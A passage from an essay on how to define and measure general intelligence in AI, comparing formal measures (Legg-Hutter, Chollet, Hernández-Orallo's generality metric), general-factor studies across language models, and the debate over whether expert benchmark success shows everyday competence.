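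Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but still described the step from definition to practical test as "not straightforward". The formula has been more useful for showing that a definition can rank a mediocre all-rounder above a world-class specialist without mentioning people. Legg's later "minimal AGI" does depend on what people can typically do, but someone could check whether a system meets it.

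### How little practice a system needs

In 2019 Chollet turned his idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills into a formula. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns credit of

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant practice it gets while learning the task. Chollet averages this credit over a range of tasks he calls the scope.

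Two programs might practise an unfamiliar card game until each wins 60% of its hands, one after 50 practice hands and the other after five million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark based on his ideas, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalises.

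Chollet's definition of intelligence applies to common sense as it does to any other skill. A language model that has read thousands of accounts of spilled drinks learned about cups from a large amount of training data, just as it learned about law. GPT-4's full marks for common sense in Hendrycks' test would therefore be very weak evidence of its intelligence in Chollet's sense, as would a high score on a medical exam. Adults also took years of experience to acquire common sense, but on this definition people are impressive because they needed to see so little before they understood cups.

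Chollet's definition favours fast learners, including children. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since children learn fast but make mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They trace the disagreement to timescale, meaning whether someone must handle a problem at once, after some practice, or only eventually. The everyday standard favours people who can already handle a task such as looking after a baby.

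*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to it. That doubt seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. People who call a retired judge intelligent are usually thinking of her judgement, and would still call her intelligent if they learned that she had been a slow student.

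Priors are also hard to count. People inherit priors from evolution, and nobody knows how many bits of experience these are worth, so directly comparing a newborn with an untrained network is close to guesswork. Chollet tried to avoid this problem with the ARC benchmark, whose puzzles are meant to require only the basic knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". This definition still compares systems with people, though on speed of learning instead of skill. The result also still depends on the choice of tasks, because a system might learn board games quickly and table manners slowly.

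Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also puts adaptation at the centre and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". This differs from the expert standard, because investigating the unknown is a different ability from knowing a lot of science. Someone who works out why a ceiling leaks only on certain days is investigating in a small way, without using any scientific knowledge. Bennett also questions the preference for simplicity behind Legg and Hutter's formula. He presents it alongside two other ways of making systems behave more intelligently, which are using more resources and, in his own proposal, choosing whatever puts the weakest constraints on what the system does.

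### Success up to a level of difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. Capability is how far up a scale of difficulty a system's successes reach in total. Generality is how consistently the system succeeds on tasks up to that difficulty. The general factor that psychologists find in test scores can't be used to measure generality, because it describes a population and doesn't show how general any one member is.

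The method starts with a difficulty for each task and then plots the rate of success at each difficulty. Take five levels, each one unit wide. One agent succeeds every time on the first three levels and never on the last two, while another succeeds 60% of the time at every level. The calculation has four steps:

1. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the plot. It is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the first agent and 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the second.
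2. *M* is the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty, using the midpoint of each level. The first agent gets 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.5. The second gets 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5) = 7.5.
3. Spread is √(2*M* − Ψ²). For the first agent this is √(9 − 9) = 0, and for the second it is √(15 − 9), or about 2.45.
4. Generality is 1 divided by spread, so it is infinite for the first agent and about 0.41 for the second.

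Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale the result to run from −1, the least general an agent of that capability could be, to 1, the most general. The table adds a third agent, which succeeds only on the hardest levels.

| Success at levels 1 to 5 | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60% | 3 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 100, 100, 100% | 3 | 3.46 | −1 |

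All three have the same average, but only the first is predictable. If it can do a task, it can do every easier one, so its user knows what to trust it with. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue from evolution that if hard tasks require more brain or energy and bring no greater reward, an animal with limited resources does best by mastering the easy ones first.

However, a more capable person can score as less general on this measure. Suppose an ordinary adult has the first agent's results, and a physicist has the same results plus a 25% success rate at level 5. The physicist's spread is about 0.83, compared with 0 for the adult, even though she can do everything the adult can. Because the measure equates generality with evenness, a system can also score as more general by losing an ability. The physicist's capability is higher, at 3.25 compared with 3, so spread and capability are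 only informative together.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to people, animals and machines. They gave maze puzzles to 496 people, whose average rescaled generality was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. In a test of completing letter series, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule.

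They also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks tried to recognise distorted pictures. The people and monkeys always scored above 60% on the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks did. These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how current systems would perform.

On a different test, which used abstract environments with little familiar content, simple programs that learned by trial and error were about as capable as the people tested and were more general. This fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that humans lose much of their advantage when nothing looks familiar. Few people would say those programs had general intelligence, which suggests that most of us expect the term to include competence in the world we live in.

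### Whose scale of difficulty?

This method depends on how the tasks are ranked by difficulty. Suppose people rank five tasks from easiest to hardest as adding two small numbers, folding a towel, writing a polite letter to a landlord, assembling a wardrobe, and proving a theorem in algebra. A machine does the addition, the letter and the proof perfectly but cannot fold the towel or assemble the wardrobe. Its success rates, in order, are 100, 0, 100, 0 and 100%, which give a spread of 2.45, the same as that of the agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every task.

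If we instead rank the same tasks by how much control of the hands they require, the sums, the letter and the theorem become the three easiest. The results in order are then 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0%, and the spread falls to zero. The machine's measured spread therefore depends on how we rank the tasks.

Moravec's estimates of how much computation each ability takes suggest a third scale, on which folding a towel is very hard and long division is trivial. An ordinary adult's abilities look scattered on that scale, because the adult can fold the towel but makes mistakes in long division.

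Anyone can make a set of all-or-nothing results look completely general by listing the successes first and calling them easy. The measure is therefore meaningful only if someone sets the difficulties before seeing the results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The first is to call a task easy if most agents in some population can do it. Difficulty then depends on the population, which is easy to distort when the agents are machines. For example, adding a thousand copies of one unusual program can make the ordinary agents look unusual.

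Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to measure difficulty by features of the task itself, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember or the amount of distortion in a picture. This can work well within one kind of task. For letter series, they used a measure from computing theory that combines the length of a program with its running time, and it predicted well which series people found hard. It is much less clear how to put an everyday task and the proof of a theorem on the same scale. They think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but until there is one, somebody has to choose how to rank everyday and expert tasks. A ranking based on how hard people find the tasks suits the everyday standard, because a system that fails at what people find easy then counts as less general, even if it proves many theorems.

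### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping "intelligence" from the evaluation of language models and keeping only generality, which they treat as performance across many tasks. They reject the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability and that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the results. Scores on different tasks may rise together just because the tasks have overlapping requirements.

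As part of their case, they compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with the models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They found that models that did well on one did not reliably do well on the other. This shows that the puzzles are a poor guide to what users like, but the puzzles may still measure intelligence, since people may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out.

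They also tell a story about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that does not exist. But they chose these outcomes themselves, so the story illustrates their position without supporting it.

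Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a weighted average over all tasks, as Majumdar's first rule does. They prove that testing on *n* independent tasks instead of one cuts the error in estimating that average by a factor of about √*n*, so testing on nine tasks makes the estimate about three times as precise. This is a good reason to test widely, but the average still depends on the mix of everyday and professional tasks.

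Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They add a measure of spread, citing the 2021 measure but using a different formula, which measures how far a model's successes lie from their own average difficulty. A model that succeeds on only the three easiest of five levels and one that succeeds on only the three hardest both get a spread of 1.5, so the formula cannot separate the cases they introduced it to separate. It also gives a model that succeeds 10% of the time at every level a spread of about 1.0, and this lower spread would make it more general than either. The 2021 version compares the first two models correctly and is the better one to use.

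Dropping the word "intelligence" removes some arguments about hidden qualities. It does nothing to settle the dispute between the everyday and expert standards, because both sides can restate their positions as views about which tasks to include and how to weight them.

### General but below human level

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that breadth and human level are separate properties that happen to coincide in humans, the only species we know to have both. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while people learn to build both and to do much else that evolution never prepared them for. He wants to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and considers the differences among humans a distraction. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from why one pigeon flies faster than another.

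Humans also have many specialised abilities, such as throwing stones and outwitting one another. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind might lack these and be weaker than a human overall, yet still be able to learn an enormous variety of subjects. He concludes that nobody should use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Whether such a mind could exist is an empirical question, but the conceptual point is convincing. It counts against both standards, since each makes human-level performance part of what "general" means.

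In October 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time were already AGI, in an early and flawed form. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was feeble by later standards but general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not. The models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, and attempt tasks nobody had trained them for, sometimes after seeing only a few examples.

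The comparison works well for range. No earlier program could attempt so many kinds of task, and mistakes alone do not make a system narrow, just as a bad cook who can make two hundred dishes is not a specialist. Two years earlier, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which would be low-level generality on their measure.

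But that measure also requires a system to be reliable on easy tasks, and GPT-4 failed completely at some that every adult finds easy, such as remembering a person from the day before. The claim is strongest if it covers only text tasks that fit within one conversation, where the early models were broad but mediocre. They often could not even start a task outside those limits, whereas ENIAC could run any program that fit in its memory, however slowly.

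### Are people general?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people think they are general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are extremely general and can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

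LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He also noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(1,000,000) possible signals, and 2^(2^(1,000,000)) possible functions that sort those signals into two classes. He estimated that describing every connection in a brain would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so brains could carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different functions, a vanishingly small share of those possible.

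The arithmetic is correct, but being unable to solve most of those sorting problems is a poor reason to call a mind specialised. Nearly all of those ways of sorting signals have no pattern, so they can be described only by listing the answer for every signal. No machine that fits in the universe could store such a list, and no one would have a use for it. Legg and Hutter's weighting includes every computable environment but gives problems like these almost no influence.

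Hassabis's argument about what brains could learn in principle has the opposite fault, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. This kind of generality therefore doesn't distinguish a person from a laptop. LeCun made a similar point when he granted that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. People stand out for how much they learn with the time and memory they actually have, which is close to Chollet's definition.

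Hassabis has the better case on that narrower question. People learn far more kinds of things than any other animal, including many that, like chess, are far removed from hunting and gathering. LeCun is still right that this range is specific to humans, and a machine could have an equally broad but different range.

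## Whether expert performance shows everyday competence

People assume that someone who has proved a difficult theorem also knows that cups can spill, and can follow a conversation, plan a journey and remember what happened last week. If the same inference worked for machines, high scores in expert fields would also be evidence of everyday competence, and the everyday and expert standards would rarely give different results. Otherwise, everyday competence needs separate tests.

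### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, however different the tests looked. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, the general factor. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many cultures and sets of tests, and in dogs, mice and orangutans. On average, two tests of human mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who beats 98% of people on one test will typically beat about 84% on the other.

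Researchers describe the strength of the general factor by how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. One method is to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

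Using fewer tests makes the factor look stronger. If all the tests correlate at 0.47, the factor accounts for 51% of the variance with twelve tests and 60% with four. Estimates for people mostly fall between 40% and 60%.

Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single mental capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. A third account is that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

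Which account is right matters a great deal for machines but hardly at all for a human mathematician, because she has a human brain and had a human childhood. If Thomson was right, performance on an expert task is evidence only about everyday tasks that draw on the same processes.

The general factor is also only part of the reason for trusting the mathematician. Nearly every adult knows that cups spill, so people would have assumed she did too, even if they had never heard about the theorem. The same assumption isn't justified for machines, since Deep Blue played chess better than anyone alive but had no information about cups.

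### A general factor in 591 language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for Spearman's pattern in machines. The published version uses scores they downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared the remaining models' scores on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than it usually does in people.

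Two of the tests are about common sense. Each HellaSwag question describes a scene, such as a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the correct answer is the most plausible continuation. Each WinoGrande question is about which of two things a sentence refers to. For example, if John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the question is which of the two places is small, the answer is the garage. The table shows how closely these two tests correlated with some of the others.

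| Other test | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Law, business ethics and philosophy | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Health and medicine | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Algebra, statistics and econometrics | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A short set of elementary mathematics questions | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Among these models, those that knew more law and medicine nearly always did better on the common-sense questions. Higher scores in mathematics were only moderate evidence of better common sense. Short tests are less reliable, which lowers their correlations, but that can't fully explain the weaker link with mathematics, because the arithmetic test had 1,319 questions.

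A correlation compares models with one another and ignores how well any of them did in absolute terms. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 100% in mathematics, and 10%, 15% and 20% on everyday tasks. The correlation is perfect, yet the model with the highest mathematics score still fails 80% of the everyday tasks. Even a general factor that explained all the variance would therefore not show that an expert machine has the everyday competence of an adult. In 2024 the gap was reversed, and the median model answered 82% of the HellaSwag questions correctly but less than 9% of the arithmetic problems.

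Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the general factor was so strong. Models don't get tired or distracted, and some of the tests had thousands of questions, so the scores contained little random error. The tests were also similar, since all were written and none covered vision, short-term memory or speed. Scores on the law and health tests correlated at 0.98, which suggests that the two tests measured almost the same thing. But the written and spoken parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the tests' similarity probably doesn't fully explain the factor's strength. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54.

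They call their finding "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether it is intelligence or achievement (what a model has picked up in training). A class of pupils who had memorised past exam papers to different extents would also show a strong general factor.

Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of positive correlations instead of a human level of ability. People with low scores show the general factor as much as people with high scores do, so a weak model could have general intelligence by this definition. The proposal matches how psychologists use the word "general", but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular machine can handle an adult's everyday tasks.

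Other studies also find positive correlations but disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis in which Ryan Burnell and others studied 29 models and found three factors and an average correlation of 0.56. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. It treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

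That criticism seems right, and it limits what any of these studies can show about everyday competence, because abilities that nobody tests can't weaken the factor. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores would not fit the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests would have missed such a gap because none of them measured memory.

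### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tracked the general factor over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande and MATH, a set of competition math problems.

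A correlation of 0.42 means that the two tests share about 18% of their variance, compared with 67% at the mean of 0.82. The weakest correlation in the set was the one most relevant to inferring common sense from skill with theorems. But the 0.42 figure is very uncertain. Developers no longer routinely report WinoGrande scores, so few recent models have scores on both tests, and Krakauer accepted correlations based on as few as five models. The 95% confidence interval around 0.42 would run from −0.73 to 0.95 with five models, and from about −0.3 to 0.8 with ten.

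Other abilities besides common sense also seem detached from the rest. In another set of benchmarks, Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions. Ilić and Gignac found correlations of 0.47 to 0.73 between mathematics and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Their figures come from far more models and are better evidence that common sense and mathematics are linked, though more weakly than most pairs of abilities.

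Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and looked at four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics and code.

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

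He attributes the fall to laboratories no longer all using the same approach. Until early 2024 every laboratory was training bigger models on more text, which improved every ability at once. Later, some developers specialised in code, and others built models that reason at length before answering.

The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence because the last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to test. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real relation between the tests, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of about 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such figures more often. A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, though it compares only seven models with another seven. None of those benchmarks tests common sense, so the result suggests that expert skills are becoming less correlated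 with one another but leaves open whether they are becoming less correlated with everyday skills.

The factor can also look stronger than it is, because newer models tend to do better on every benchmark. In the same way, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor is therefore more than a side effect of progress, at least for the kinds of tasks he could include.

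Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but his evidence is much weaker than he suggests. After he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Subtracting a model's overall level makes its remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a higher score on one test has to be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests of about equal weight, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

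Shared factors, such as size and overlapping training text, raise many of the models' scores together. But a laboratory can also improve one skill by training a model on it, without the other experience a person gains before acquiring that skill. Human mathematicians, for example, all spent years handling everyday objects and living around other people before they learned mathematics.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

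Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue in the journal *Nature* that the evidence from expert performance is enough. The four authors work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. The steps below follow the accounts by Erika Johnson for the University of California and by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

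1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator lacks it.
2. It does not require perfection, since people make mistakes even in their own fields. It does not require mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of humans.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
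4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.
5. The leading language models meet the first two tiers. They don't need to meet the third, because hardly any human does.
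6. General intelligence is the best explanation of this record. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Chen and colleagues use the same method on several objections. They answer critics who say that models learn inefficiently by pointing out that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year. They answer the complaint that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another objection is that models act only when given a task, and here they cite the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked.

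The second step is persuasive, and supporters of the everyday standard can accept it, since ordinary adults are imperfect and far from universal. The reply about learning works only if general intelligence consists of skills one already has, and Chollet denies that it does.

The evidence in the fourth step has a gap between its two lowest tiers. The lowest requires less than ordinary adult life does, and the next requires olympiad medals. No tier is reserved for everyday abilities such as looking after a baby for a weekend or keeping track of a friend's troubles over several months. Practical reasoning appears only as one item in the expert tier. Tiers like these work for people because anyone who wins an olympiad medal has almost certainly acquired the ordinary abilities on the way. Using them for machines assumes that machines acquire abilities in the same order.

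The main result in the lowest tier comes from a Turing test that other researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in March 2025. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the real people as human. This achievement makes it hard to claim that models cannot hold a natural conversation. But a perfect imitation would be judged human only as often as real people were, so a machine that does better has matched the judges' idea of how a human writes. Judges also learn little from typing questions to a stranger about whether that stranger could run a household.

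In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the last step. He imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He says that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of everything known about the case. For example, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations.

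The imaginary table shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things, which few people on either side need to deny. Maudlin's point about background knowledge is more useful here. An observer who learns that a person proved a theorem already knows that she is human, and this is most of the reason to conclude that she has common sense. If the prover is instead a machine trained on millions of mathematical problems, the proof is still good evidence that it can do mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can do anything else. Background knowledge can also help the machine's case. A model trained on many descriptions of family life has had a chance to learn about it that Deep Blue never had.

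Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve a body. They could reply that moving one's hands is not a cognitive task, but their conclusion would then cover a range of tasks that leaves out much of everyday life. *Turing cycles*, a short philosophical reply, makes a similar point about the whole question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, which machines therefore have in one sense but not in another.

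### Benchmark success and flexible competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that no amount of benchmark success establishes general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their *Nature* reply, they say the term has always meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard.

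The historical case for calling the economic reading a later redefinition is weaker than presented. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about running factories and planning battles, so the economic reading is about as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg and Hutter, cited for the original meaning, proposed a formula that gives everyday situations almost no weight.

People who doubt that expert performance shows everyday competence argue mainly that a benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and that developers can train a model on questions very like those in the test. Different processes can also produce the same answer. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but that doesn't show they had a human's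 general understanding of people.

A 2025 study by Gu and others examined models that answer medical questions. The models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the test. If a model can answer a question correctly without the information it should need, a correct answer when it has that information is poor evidence that it used it. A high score on such a test may therefore not show medical expertise, let alone the everyday judgement a doctor would need.

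Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. But according to VentureBeat, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that problem had not stayed open for lack of attempts. The Erdős example no longer describes the limits of AI in mathematics, though the warning that success in mathematics shows only mathematical ability still holds.

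They also wrote that models struggle with reasoning over long periods. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The claim is therefore wrong about long tasks in general. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about long, messy tasks such as arranging care for an elderly parent.

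Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on studies from 2023 to conclude that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. "A small fraction" no longer describes GPT-6 Astra's results on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, although neither covers whole jobs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also quote an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Later results have not yet confirmed or refuted this forecast, which depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how capable it is.

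Their example of how easily a Turing test's judges can be fooled is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy so that judges would excuse its mistakes. GPT-4.5's result is far stronger than any of Goostman's, so the comparison now does little to discredit the models. The example still supports a fair criticism of the test, which is that it rewards a machine for seeming human.

Their most relevant example compares how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers even if the material included warnings about uncertainty. Knowing when to say "I'm not sure" is part of everyday judgement, and scoring only the final verdicts would not have revealed this difference.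 Newer models may well do better, but finding out would require repeating the comparison, because success at proving theorems would not show it.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we can't infer everyday competence from expert success, or a lack of general intelligence from a foolish mistake. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field.

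They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight them. In their view, an intelligence can't simply be above or below the human level, because it will be above on some things and below on others. So an AI could exceed people in many fields without its abilities ever resembling an adult's.

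Their main example is a program that recognises objects in pictures. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that no person would notice, and the program will then name the wrong object with high confidence. Critics took this as proof that such programs had learned nothing about the objects. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed by experiment that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Relying on these features works very well on most pictures, but it also caused the mistakes. People make consistent visual mistakes too, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal if arrowheads at their ends point in different directions.

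A wrong answer to an easy question is weaker evidence of incompetence in a machine than in a person. Suppose a competent adult gets a certain easy question wrong one time in a hundred, and someone without everyday competence gets it wrong half the time. A wrong answer is then 50 times as likely from the second person, so it is strong evidence that the person who gave it lacks everyday competence. Now suppose a generally capable but strange machine gets such questions wrong one time in five, and a machine without general ability gets them wrong half the time. A wrong answer is then only two and a half times as likely from the less capable machine.

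The same calculation limits the defence. Five unrelated failures would together give a factor of nearly 100, about as strong as the evidence from one or two failures by an adult. The failures have to be unrelated because five versions of one trick question may all expose the same weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel confine their claim to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks, where it is convincing. It doesn't excuse a machine that fails at many different things adults find easy, or at one that many others depend on, such as remembering.

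Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position weakens the case made by Chen and colleagues, because success in competitions and exams may not carry over to other tasks. But it also makes an adult's mix of abilities seem an odd requirement, since that mix reflects one species' history. Supporters of the everyday standard can answer that they chose the comparison with adults on purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is relative to the goals and environments of interest, and anyone who wants help at home is interested in the environments where adults live.

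### What a theorem is evidence of

When a person or machine proves a theorem, the probability that they have everyday competence depends on how likely that competence was beforehand and how much more likely it makes the proof. Suppose 49 in 50 adults have everyday competence, and those who have it are three times as likely to prove a theorem. A proof then raises the odds that an adult has it from 49:1 to 147:1, a probability of more than 99%. For an unfamiliar kind of machine, someone might start with even odds, and the same factor of three would raise the probability only to 75%. If the machine could have learned mathematics almost as easily without everyday competence, the factor might be 1.2, and the probability would rise only to about 55%.

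These numbers are invented, but research on general factors suggests that the real factor varies from one everyday ability to another. Thomson's account of overlapping processes helps predict where it will be large. To find a long proof, a machine has to understand a problem stated in words, keep track of what it has established, and notice when a step fails. Success is therefore fair evidence that it can follow complicated written instructions, but much weaker evidence that it would notice that a guest is upset, because finding a proof requires nothing similar.

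The kind of expertise matters for the same reason. Ilić and Gignac found that common-sense scores correlated more strongly with knowledge of law and medicine than with skill in mathematics, and tests of practical work should be even more informative. A machine that had worked unsupervised for a year as a family doctor, with patients who forgot things, lied and missed appointments, would have shown a good deal of everyday competence. A perfect score on a medical exam shows much less, because exams leave out most of those difficulties.

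Models that know more about expert fields tend to score higher on written common-sense questions, so expert performance can be evidence of how well a model will answer those questions. It doesn't show that a machine has an adult's all-round competence, and it is weakest as evidence of abilities that the expert task never uses. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks' test but couldn't remember a person it had met the day before.

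## Results on tasks that ordinary people find easy

Researchers who doubt that high scores on expert tests show everyday competence have built separate tests of everyday competence. They usually look for questions that nearly everyone gets right and current models get wrong, then publish both scores. On almost every written test of this kind, the best AI systems have since matched the human score or come within a few points of it. The significance of these results depends on which people set the human score and how the designers picked the questions.

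### Pronouns and plausible endings

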